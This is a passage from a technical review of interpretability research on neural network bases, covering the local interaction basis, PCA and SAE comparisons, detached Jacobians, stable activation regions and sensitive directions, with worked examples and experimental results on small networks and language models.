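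Another argument connects degeneracy with modules, groups of features that interact mostly with one another. If two modules don't interact, a parameter change in one that doesn't affect the loss will still not affect it when the other module changes. Interactions can make some of these changes affect the loss, so modular networks should tend to have lower effective parameter counts, and training should favour them. Bushnaq and colleagues use this to derive a rule for combining the strengths of connections between modules. With ε = 0.0001, two connections of strength 0.1 restrict the modules about as much as one of strength 1. They acknowledge that the argument could fail, for example if real tasks have no modular solutions with low loss. The argument also concerns how to group features after they have been found, and it doesn't show that the interaction basis finds the right ones.

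Invariance alone can't select interpretable axes, because too many bases have it. Suppose an analyst computes the interaction basis, fixes the signs by some rule, and then always rotates the first two coordinates by 30 degrees. The resulting basis is just as invariant as the original. Unlike these alternatives, the interaction basis has both uncorrelated coordinates and a diagonal M, but these are statistical properties, and neither guarantees that the coordinates are interpretable.

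In the two-dimensional example, a person would describe the network as copying two inputs and adding them, but the interaction coordinates are 1.40f₁ + 0.85f₂ and −0.17f₁ + 1.13f₂. These mixtures change when the variances change, although the network still performs the same operation. The same problem arises in the earlier example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, whitening leaves the directions unchanged, so the interaction basis consists of the same two diagonals as the eigenvectors of M. A method that treats all invertible changes of coordinates alike does not single out the neuron axes, even when the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

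Otto and colleagues' result shows that such a basis can be useful without being interpretable. They wanted coordinates that preserve a simulation's future outputs, and their proof doesn't require those coordinates to have simple descriptions. Interpretability researchers do need simple descriptions, and only tests on real networks can show whether the basis provides them. In the companion paper's tests, the local version gave somewhat clearer results than PCA in toy networks, but its features in language models were no more interpretable than PCA's.

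Later work suggests that curvature does carry some meaning for large groups of directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) applied a similar factored approximation to the MLP weights of the language model OLMo-2 7B. They estimated the activation and gradient matrices from about 20 million tokens and ordered the resulting directions by curvature. At the MLP input in layer 22, the top 10% of activation directions responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text than to memorised text, while the bottom 50% responded 23% more strongly to memorised text. The SVD of the weights gave no such consistent order.

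Removing low-curvature components reduced the model's recitation of memorised passages. It also impaired arithmetic and the recall of facts, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to find facts in a supplied text. So a direction that is nearly flat on average can still be needed for specialised computation on a few inputs. One alternative is to look for degeneracy on individual inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method for finding weight components that can be removed on some inputs but not on others. The method is designed to use as few components as possible for each input.

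The conjecture also depends on the assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Apollo Research, where most of the work took place, explained that the researchers started with this assumption partly to keep the first version of the theory simple and partly to make a different bet from the rest of the field. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that avoiding the independence assumptions might itself require a basis with more directions than dimensions.

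## The local interaction basis tested on four networks

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the local version of the interaction basis (LIB), which takes M from the next layer's features, on two small networks and two language models. They compared it with PCA. LIB starts with PCA, so the comparison shows what the gradients add.

### Working backwards from the last layer

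An analyst first chooses which layers to include, usually one after every attention and MLP layer. The algorithm then starts at the last of these layers:

1. At the last layer, subtract the mean activation and rotate to the PCA axes, without rescaling. The resulting coordinates are this layer's features.
2. Go back one layer, subtract the mean activation and whiten the result, dropping any axis with almost no variance.
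3. Compute M for the next layer's features, taking gradients with respect to these whitened coordinates.
4. Rotate to the eigenvectors of M, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are this layer's features.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the first chosen layer.

The scaling in step 4 carries information about importance backwards through the network. For example, suppose the next layer has one feature scaled by 10, because later layers depend on it heavily, and another scaled by 1. In the current layer, a unit step along direction a changes the first feature by 1 before scaling, and a unit step along direction b changes the second by 3. After scaling, the changes are 10 and 3, so the entries of M are 100 and 9, and direction a ranks first. Without the scaling, the entries would be 1 and 9, and direction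 b would rank first.

In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each attention and MLP layer, so a layer's output alone doesn't determine the later activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore joined the stream and the layer's activations into one vector. They also treated the variance used in normalisation as a separate feature, because otherwise every feature before the normalisation would appear to interact with every feature after it.

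Attention makes M harder to compute, because a feature at one position can affect features at many later positions, and M must include the sum of the squares of all these effects. To save time, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each later position a random sign, +1 or −1, and took the gradient of the signed sum. Suppose an activation affects a feature at two later positions, with gradients 3 and 4. The correct sum of squares is 25. The signed sum is ±7 or ±1, so its square is equally likely to be 49 or 1, which averages to 25. The researchers used only one set of signs for each text, because processing another text gives new data as well as new signs. The method is exact for MLP layers, because they don't move information between positions.

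### Interaction graphs and edge ablation

The next step is to draw a graph with a node for each feature and an edge for each pair of features in adjacent layers. Integrated gradients gives the strength of each edge by dividing a feature's value among the earlier features that produced it. The method multiplies each earlier feature's value by the later feature's average gradient with respect to it, as all the earlier features scale together from zero to their actual values.

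For example, suppose a feature is the product ab, with a = 2 and b = 3. As a and b grow from zero, the gradient with respect to a rises from 0 to 3, averaging 1.5, so a receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. Likewise, b receives 3, and the two shares add up to the product, 6. Using only the final gradients would give a and b 6 each, for a total of 12, twice the product. An edge's strength is the root-mean-square of its share over the dataset, so positive and negative shares don't cancel.

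Bushnaq and colleagues tested how many edges matter by removing the weakest ones and measuring the network's performance. They removed the edge from feature j to feature i by setting j to zero when computing i, but leaving j unchanged when computing the other features in i's layer. They then searched for the smallest number of edges that kept performance above a threshold. A basis that needs fewer edges has sparser interactions, which should make the graph easier to understand.

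This test assumes that edge strength is a good guide to importance. An edge's strength is proportional to the scale of the feature it leads to, and LIB scales features by their effect on later layers, while PCA does not. PCA may therefore need more edges partly because the test removes its edges in a worse order, even if its interactions are equally sparse. Ranking the edges in both bases by how much damage removing each one does would separate these effects.

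### Modular addition

The first test used one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier research found that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine them to get the answer, so an interpretable feature should mostly follow one frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five models from different random seeds, and all five reached 100% accuracy.

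LIB was better than PCA at leaving out information that the network doesn't use. In the residual stream between the attention and MLP layers, the researchers inspected the first 25 features in each basis for each seed and counted those with visible incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They found 14 in PCA and 3 in LIB. They describe this as a rough measure that probably includes some false positives, and six of the PCA features came from a single seed. Just before the final weight matrix, where PCA is easy to fix, PCA had many more irrelevant features and LIB had none.

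The features that remained were not consistently more interpretable. For each seed, the researchers counted how many of the top ten features in each layer had at least 90% of their variance explained by a single frequency term. LIB and PCA had equal counts in three seeds. In the other two, LIB had 14 to PCA's 16 and 13 to PCA's 5, so LIB's higher total depends entirely on the last seed.

The edge test required the models to keep 99.9% accuracy. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all five seeds across the attention layer, but in only three across the MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the attention result as tentative evidence of sparser interactions and the MLP result as unclear.

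They also used a clustering algorithm to divide the graph into modules. In one model, the modules mostly separated the different frequencies, as one would hope. But the researchers had chosen this model because its modules were the clearest of the five, and they had adjusted a setting of the algorithm for it.

### Animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10

LIB's clearest success was on five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. In every layer of all five networks, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. In the network described in most detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, while the two hidden layers have 3,600 possible edges between them. The networks were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 46.6 to 48.4%, compared with 41% for logistic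 regression on the raw pixels. They probably relied on simple cues such as colour and brightness, which may suit a basis with few directions.

The strongest path through the graph linked features that separate animals from vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image from one group scores higher than one from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One LIB direction in the final layer scored 0.932, almost as high as the whole network's 0.946. In the PCA basis, several directions each carried part of the distinction. So in this case LIB found a single direction that later layers use and that has a simple description.

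The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the direction could also have had another function. To check, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which they take as evidence for their interpretation.

However, this intervention gives the network the correct answer to whether the image shows an animal or a vehicle. The network gets this distinction wrong for 11.8% of images, so we would expect an improvement if later layers use the direction to separate the groups. The result is therefore good evidence about what the later layers read from the direction, but weaker evidence that the remaining 46% of the variance is noise, because the benefit of the true label could outweigh the loss of other useful information. Using the average for the group that the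 network predicts would test whether that variance is noise more directly, since it adds no outside information.

### GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT-2 small and to TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. In the middle of GPT-2 small, the first four LIB directions were easy to interpret. They tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. One direction identified the first token, another rose steadily with position, and the other two rose and fell in waves. PCA found very similar directions, so finding them did not require gradients.

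The other directions were mostly hard to interpret. One had its highest values on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but many texts that did not fit this description also activated it. Another responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but its moderate values did not fit this pattern. Of three more directions chosen at random, two had no apparent meaning, and one responded to words about watching at one end of its range but had no clear meaning elsewhere.

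LIB's directions were about as interpretable as PCA's, and PCA is a weak baseline. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, on tests of steering models and detecting concepts. The LIB researchers also had the subjective impression that SAE features were easier to interpret than LIB's.

For the edge test, they allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, which they acknowledge is fairly large and arbitrary. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in either the LIB or the PCA basis. LIB did slightly better in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. Even with 768 features on each side, keeping 5 to 20% of the edges would leave roughly 30,000 to 120,000 between two layers, far too many to inspect. In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. Apollo Research described the improvement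 in sparsity as slight for TinyStories-1M and absent for GPT-2 small when it announced the results.

The graphs were also hard to interpret. The few clear patterns concerned normalisation and the effect of position on attention, and the clustering algorithm found no meaningful modules.

### Gradients to the final layer

LIB looks only one layer ahead, so one might suspect that it misses effects that matter much later. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by computing the original, global version, which takes gradients of the final layer's features. They ran it on modular addition and TinyStories-1M and found similar graphs and similar sparsity. In one modular addition model, the two versions needed nearly the same number of edges:

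| Version | Edges across attention | Edges across the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 133 | 82 |
| Global | 131 | 82 |

They preferred the local version because it takes less compute, and they didn't report the global version for GPT-2 small. The results still suggest that looking only one layer ahead isn't the main problem. The result for the eight-layer TinyStories-1M is more relevant, because a one-layer transformer has little downstream computation for the local version to miss.

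### More features than dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues think superposition is the most likely explanation for the failure in language models. Several later results make this plausible, although none of them tests LIB.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares how well PCA and SAEs reconstruct activations from 64 numbers per token, after setting aside the first PCA direction. In GPT-2, the next 64 PCA directions left 54% of the variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 PCA directions separately for each token reduced this to 36%, and an SAE reduced it to 14%. The SAE also did best in the eight other models tested. Part of its advantage comes from having more directions to choose from, and PCA isn't designed to find the orthogonal axes that give the sparsest description. But if a few orthogonal directions were enough to describe each token, the gap would probably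 be smaller.

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the LIB paper, has since tested how later layers respond to larger changes. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early activations towards various directions and measured how much rotation it took to substantially change activations near the end of the model. They then compared mixtures of two directions with each direction alone, and modelled the response by adding up the components of the change, each raised to a power p.

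If p is 2, the response is a quadratic form, as it is for M. A quadratic form has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the layer has dimensions, so it can't single out a larger set of features. If p is above 2, the later layers respond more strongly to a change along one direction than to an equally large change spread over two directions.

For directions that separate contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3 across six language models. It was also above 2 for SAE directions, which were tested in one model, but about 2 for PCA and random directions. This suggests that later layers respond differently to some directions in a way that M doesn't capture. Small changes to the activations also had very little effect. M is built from the effects of infinitesimal changes, so it may miss the features that matter when activations move further.

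A reader of Apollo Research's announcement raised a related concern about attention. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes barely affect the head, so the gradients are close to zero even if a larger change would matter. A reply reported that averaging gradients along the path from a baseline gave similar results, and instead attributed the problem to representations with more features than dimensions. The reply gave no numbers, so it is only weak evidence against the concern.

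Superposition is only one possible explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons inside MLP layers give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. The neuron axes are a basis with as many directions as the hidden layer has dimensions, but LIB can't single them out because it treats all invertible changes of coordinates alike. So in the MLP layers, the problem may be how LIB chooses its axes rather than how many it has. This argument is weaker for the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Each of GPT-2's MLP layers has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the directions those neurons read from the stream already outnumber its dimensions.

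### The amount of data

For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues used 51 million tokens for the PCA step but only 512,000 for M, which took about 24 hours to compute on a GPU. For TinyStories-1M, they used 10 million tokens for M, about 20 times as many, and LIB's advantage over PCA was more consistent. They suggest that the larger dataset or the smaller model could be responsible. Computing M for TinyStories-1M from 512,000 tokens would help show which.

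The researchers chose not to repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data, because the graph would have been too dense to use even if the share of removable edges had risen from 80% to 90%. The TinyStories result supports this decision, since more data may have made the interactions sparser but didn't make the features interpretable. A lack of data therefore probably doesn't explain the main failure.

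### The averaging rule

LIB combines the Jacobians of different inputs by averaging JᵀJ into a matrix M, which the researchers describe as a guess at the best basis for a whole dataset. A simple example shows how this can fail. Suppose a layer's whitened coordinates are x₁ and x₂, the next layer's features are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the inputs fall equally often in all four quadrants. Each feature responds on half the inputs, so M is diagonal with both entries equal to one half. Any two perpendicular directions are then eigenvectors of M, so LIB does not favor x₁ and x₂ over any rotation of them. But the graph has only two edges in the x₁, x₂ basis, compared with four when the basis is rotated by 45 degrees.

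The problem comes from using squares. The total of the squared Jacobian entries is the same for every rotation, since rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The total of their absolute values changes with the rotation, and in this example it averages 1 per input for x₁ and x₂ and 1.41 for the diagonals, so a rule that minimised it would find the sparser graph.

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a project that Heimersheim mentored, is the closest thing to a retest of LIB and gives some idea of how much such a rule might help. It applied almost the same edge test to SAE features, ranking edges by integrated gradients, removing the weakest, and measuring how far the model's predictions changed at each stage. One type of SAE it compared, the Jacobian SAE, is trained with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the Jacobian's entries.

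In a four-layer toy model, Jacobian SAEs improved the total score across the MLP layers by 8.5% over ordinary SAEs. The scores improved in the middle two layers and worsened in the first and last. The researchers suspect poor tuning caused the first layer's result. The penalty helped only modestly, but these SAEs differ from LIB in too many ways to show what a better rule would do for an orthogonal basis.

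Fillingham and colleagues also tested SAEs that reuse features from earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, these improved the edge score by 38.7% relative to the number of possible edges. But in a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each type, human judges preferred the new features 342 times, the ordinary ones 348 times, and neither in the rest. Sparser interactions evidently don't guarantee more interpretable features. LIB's theory relied on the assumption that the two go together, so this result bears on LIB's aims as well as its methods.

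### Similarity between gradients and activations

LIB may also resemble PCA because training makes activations and gradients vary along similar directions. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports that, as a convolutional network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, its Jacobian came to lie largely along the leading PCA directions.

If G and M had the same eigenvectors, the second rotation in LIB would only reorder the PCA axes. This could explain why the two bases found the same positional directions in GPT-2. It can't be the whole explanation, because LIB and PCA differed clearly in the small CIFAR-10 networks. It would explain why LIB is no better than PCA, but not why PCA's directions are hard to interpret. Measuring the angles between the LIB and PCA directions in each network would be a direct check.

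### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, published by Apollo Research in January 2025, makes a broader argument. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe how the activations vary, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. It argues that a method that looks only at one layer's activations will tend to find features of the activations. This applies to PCA and ordinary SAEs, but LIB was designed to avoid the problem by including gradients.

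In one of the post's examples, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with a single active feature if it learns the four combinations, such as "red square", so a penalty on active features favours these over separate features for colour and shape. The activations alone can't show which description matches the model.

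LIB would do better if colour and shape varied independently and later layers responded more strongly to one than to the other. Whitening would then make colour and shape perpendicular, and the unequal responses would make them the eigenvectors of M. If later layers responded equally to both, the eigenvalues would be equal and LIB couldn't determine the axes, as in the ReLU example.

In another example, ten neurons together approximate x². Later layers use only one direction, the weighted sum that gives x², but the activations also vary in other directions as a side effect of the computation. PCA would probably not find the important direction, but LIB would find it immediately because the gradients all point along it.

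The advantage disappears when the layer computes many functions together. In the post's example, 80,000 such functions share 40,000 neurons and write to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Since the output matrix has only 10,000 outputs, M can have at most 10,000 nonzero eigenvalues. LIB could discard the many directions that the matrix maps to zero, but it couldn't give each of the 80,000 functions its own direction.

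The post lists methods that apply PCA jointly to activations and gradients among those that use more of the network's structure, which would include LIB. But its writers doubt that any public method, in its standard form, can handle all their examples, so they no longer think using gradients is enough, though they still consider it a step in the right direction.

Some readers thought the title went too far. One argued that interpretable concepts such as "red square" are useful even if the model divides its computation differently. Another said that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output responds as expected. A member of the group replied that the main task of a decomposition is to work out the model's own features from its later computations, so having to do this afterwards concedes the point. The CIFAR-10 intervention illustrates the disagreement, because it confirmed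 that later layers used the direction for animals and vehicles but did not show whether they also used it for anything else.

LIB's creators suggested extending it to more directions than the activations have dimensions. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes one way to combine the two ideas, by projecting activations onto the most sensitive directions before training an SAE. Several of the LIB researchers moved to decomposing the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied this approach to a language model with 67 million parameters.

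## Jacobians taken at a single input

LIB and the other bases built from M combine the Jacobians of many inputs, and how they combine them may be part of why LIB did poorly on language models. Using the Jacobian at a single input avoids this step. The SVD of that Jacobian gives the directions later layers respond to most at that input, and in some networks the Jacobian also reproduces the whole output.

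### ReLU networks without biases

Suppose a network takes two inputs and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (3, 1), y is 4 + 4 = 8. The Jacobian is the row (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (3, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives 9 − 1 = 8, which equals y. At (1, 3), the second ReLU outputs zero, so the Jacobian is (1, 1). Multiplying it by the input gives 4, which also equals y.

The same is true of every ReLU network without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. With the set of active ReLUs fixed, the network is a product of matrices, so y = J(x)x. A bias would break the equality. If the first ReLU had a bias of 1, y at (3, 1) would be 9, but the Jacobian and J(x)x would stay the same.

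Each of these matrices is exact throughout a region of inputs, called a polytope, in which the same ReLUs are active. In the example, the row (3, −1) is exact wherever x₁ > |x₂|.

### The detached Jacobian

Some operations in language models don't have this property. RMSNorm, for example, turns (1, 7), whose root-mean-square size is 5, into (0.2, 1.4). Doubling the input doesn't change the result, and neither does a small step in the vector's direction, so the true Jacobian times the vector is zero instead of (0.2, 1.4).

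Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gets around this by treating part of each nonlinear operation as a constant:

- In normalisation, the constant is the divisor. For (1, 7), normalisation becomes multiplication by 0.2, which gives the right result.
- In attention, the constants are the shares of attention, so each head's output is a fixed weighted sum over tokens.
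- In MLP layers, the constant is the gate. For example, the Swish function multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z, and Golden holds that number at its current value.

Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian, after the software command that removes a term from the gradient calculation. The command doesn't change the model's output. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and y is the final vector from which the model computes its logits, then

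y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + …

with one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each token. The method requires layers without biases, which many open models have.

The detached Jacobian divides up the network's output at one input, whereas the derivative describes how the output would change if the input changed. The two agree for ReLU, because the gate is 0 or 1 and stays constant within a polytope. For Swish, they can differ even in sign. At z = −2, the gate is about 0.12, so the detached slope is 0.12, but the true slope is −0.09 because raising z also increases the gate value, which makes the output more negative. The detached Jacobian also leaves out any effect that a token has by changing where a head attends. In a language model, its singular vectors therefore don't rank directions by downstream sensitivity in the sense that M does.

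### What an exact reconstruction establishes

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. In double precision, the relative error of the reconstructed output was below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian did not reconstruct the output closely. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, covered models up to Llama 3.3 70B and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it is almost certainly rounding error.

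But matching one output at one input is a weak test of a matrix, because infinitely many matrices pass it. For a single token, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² sends x to y, yet it contains no information about how the network computed y. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it follows the network's own operations, but those operations don't determine it uniquely. The gated MLP layers in these models multiply two functions of the stream. Suppose the two factors, a and b, are linear in the input and equal 2 and 3 at this input. Holding a constant gives the map 2b, and holding b constant gives 3a. Both equal 6 at this input, but they have different read directions.

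### Low rank and decoded directions

Golden measured how many directions matter using the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first position had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A single pair of directions therefore accounts for roughly 99% of the sum in Qwen and 94% in Llama.

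Golden decoded the write directions with the unembedding and the read directions by finding the nearest input embeddings. Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most" after "The bridge out of Marin is the". The leading write directions decoded to words such as "most" and "first". The read directions decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens.

The arithmetic partly guarantees that the predicted word will appear among the write directions, because the contributions of all the tokens add up to the vector that produces the prediction. A rank-one matrix can write along only one direction, so if one token's contribution dominates, its write direction must decode to the predicted word. The other directions are more informative but harder to judge. In Qwen 3 14B, they decoded to nothing intelligible in the early layers, to words about bridges and exits by layer 25, and to places including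 Kuwait, Edmonton and Tulsa in the last layer. Golden describes these places as locations with notable bridges, but that description would fit most cities on a river or coast.

Golden also used the matrices to steer Qwen 3 8B. Golden took the detached Jacobian for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into that layer's activations. The model then continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as validation that the matrix captures semantic content. However, a matrix with a rank near one produces almost the same direction whatever its input, so the effect may be no different from adding a fixed vector.

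### A different basis for every input

The basis is exact for the input at which the Jacobian is taken, but it can be wrong for other inputs. Even in the small ReLU network, the read direction is (3, −1) at the input (3, 1) and (1, 1) at the input (1, 3), a difference of 63 degrees. Nearby inputs in a ReLU network share a matrix, but Golden says that the detached Jacobian of a language model becomes extremely different a short distance away and must be recomputed for every text.

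One can look for the same feature in many texts, but the first singular vectors of the Jacobians for two texts share only their position when ordered by singular value, so a name given to one doesn't apply to the other. Golden suggests computing the matrices for many predictions and looking for patterns among them. Another option is to average Jacobians over many texts, which gives a single fixed matrix that is no longer exact.

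The true Jacobians of single layers seem to vary less. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared their leading singular directions. A similarity of 1 means that the directions and their relative gains match. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about one concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The comparison used write directions, so it doesn't show that the read directions, which would form a basis for the layer's own activations, are equally stable. Differences can also build up over many layers, which may be why Shafran and Geva's best directions for a concept varied so much between contexts.

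### How far a first-order description reaches

The true Jacobian's prediction error usually grows with the square of the step size, and it can be large once a step crosses into another polytope. In the ReLU example, the Jacobian at (3, 1) predicts that moving to (1, 3) will lower y from 8 to 0. The actual value is 4, because the second ReLU's output can't go below zero.

The Jacobian predicts a language model's response to small steps fairly well. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) added multiples of a chosen vector to a layer's input and compared the response with the Jacobian's prediction. The error was about 5% for multiples below 0.1. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that the size of a disturbance at later layers grew as the 0.993 power of its initial size, close to the power of 1 for an exactly linear response. Below a certain step size, rounding dominates the response.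 *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that most microscopic steps changed nothing, while a few caused sudden jumps.

*FishBack* (2026) reports that its 30-step steering method was more accurate when it used the first Jacobian throughout than when it estimated a new one at each step. The paper's explanation is that the errors in estimating each new Jacobian were larger than the real changes between steps. This result is useful for steering, but it depends on how noisy the estimates are as well as on how linear the model is.

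### Stable regions

The distances between real activations are much larger than these steps. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* reported that GPT-2's output barely changes at first as one moves away from a real activation, but changes immediately as one moves away from a random one.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what happens on the way from one real activation to another. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token, and replaced A with

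A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved. They used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, and models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

In trained models, the output typically stayed nearly constant, changed sharply partway along, then stayed nearly constant again. In untrained models, the change was close to linear. The change became sharper with training and model size. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions with boundaries between them. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

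A Jacobian computed inside a flat region can miss the boundary. For example, suppose the output along the path is 1/(1 + e^(10 − 20α)), which rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The slope at A is about 0.0009, so a first-order approximation there predicts a change of about 0.0009 over the whole path, even though the slope reaches 5 halfway along.

These regions are also much larger than polytopes. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between two prompts, while the output usually crossed only one boundary. So the Jacobian can change many times without an important change in the model's prediction.

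Janiak and colleagues suggest, on weaker evidence, that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of passages with an almost linear path consistently ended in the same token, such as "the" or a comma, even when they had nothing else in common, while pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably represents mainly the token there, so the regions may separate tokens rather than meanings.

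More recent work confirms that derivatives at a single point miss this structure. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations along circles that kept their length constant and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. The rate of change at the activation itself did not distinguish real activations from synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance. But on a circle through two real activations, the rate rose to a peak between them, forming a barrier that synthetic pairs lacked. The height of this barrier separated real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model.

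The synthetic activations had the same G as the real ones, so neither G nor the size of the derivative at one point is enough to find these boundaries. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that combinations of SAE directions also lacked the plateaus that surround real activations, even when they matched some of the statistics of real combinations.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

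If later layers respond mainly to features, then a finite step along a feature should change the output more than an equally long step in another direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that the result of this test depends heavily on which other direction is used. They perturbed the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Their steps had lengths up to 101, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations.

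Heimersheim and Mendel had found that steps towards another real activation had more effect than steps towards a random one. Both kinds of step partly subtract the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction has a large effect of its own. They removed the subtraction by stepping along the difference between two other activations. Real and random activations then gave almost the same result, provided the random ones had the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Directions chosen uniformly at random had less effect than either, so part of any apparent sensitivity comes from moving along directions in which activations already vary.

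SAE directions always had more effect than uniformly random ones, but only some had more effect than the fairer baseline. Directions from sparser SAEs had larger effects. Directions from SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs, which Lee and Heimersheim had not expected.

Step length mattered too. When they moved activations along SAE reconstruction errors, the effect for the SAEs trained on predictions stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. These directions would therefore look unimportant if measured only with small steps.

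### Deep causal transcoding

One response is to search for directions using finite steps from the start. Mack and Turner proposed a way to do this in *Deep causal transcoding*, a 2024 post. They add a vector v to the residual stream, record the resulting change about ten or more layers later, and fit a shallow network to these changes:

change ≈ g(r₁·v)w₁ + g(r₂·v)w₂ + …

Here rᵢ and wᵢ are read and write directions, and g is a function chosen in advance. If g(z) = z and the steps are small, the best fit is the Jacobian of those layers, and its SVD gives the directions.

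With a linear g, the fit alone doesn't determine the directions, because one can mix the read directions and undo the mixing in the write directions. The SVD chooses among the possible directions by requiring orthogonality, but a nonlinear g can determine them from the computation itself. Suppose the change is (v₁², v₂²) and g(z) = z². In the diagonal coordinates a = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and b = (v₁ − v₂)/√2, v₁² becomes a²/2 + ab + b²/2. No linear combination of a² and b² can produce the term ab, so only the original axes fit. LIB could not distinguish between bases in this way in the example with two ReLUs.

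Mack and Turner report that the read directions work as steering vectors with coherent effects, and that removing the write directions from the activations changes the model's behaviour predictably. They contrast their use of many layers with work that takes the Jacobian of only a few. But LIB's global version did no better than the local one, so finite steps and a nonlinear fit may matter more than the number of layers.

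A large finite effect does not prove that a direction is a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested directions from Mack and Turner's earlier method, which searches for the directions that most change later activations. The median exponent p was 2.16, slightly above the value of 2 that M implies, so later layers respond somewhat more to these directions than to mixtures of them. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p, their preliminary results included many that did not otherwise behave like features.

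## The Jacobian averaged over many texts

The Jacobian at a single input gives directions that may not apply to other inputs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic averaged a language model's Jacobians over many texts to get one fixed set of directions, each labelled with a token. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

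### One direction for each token

For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

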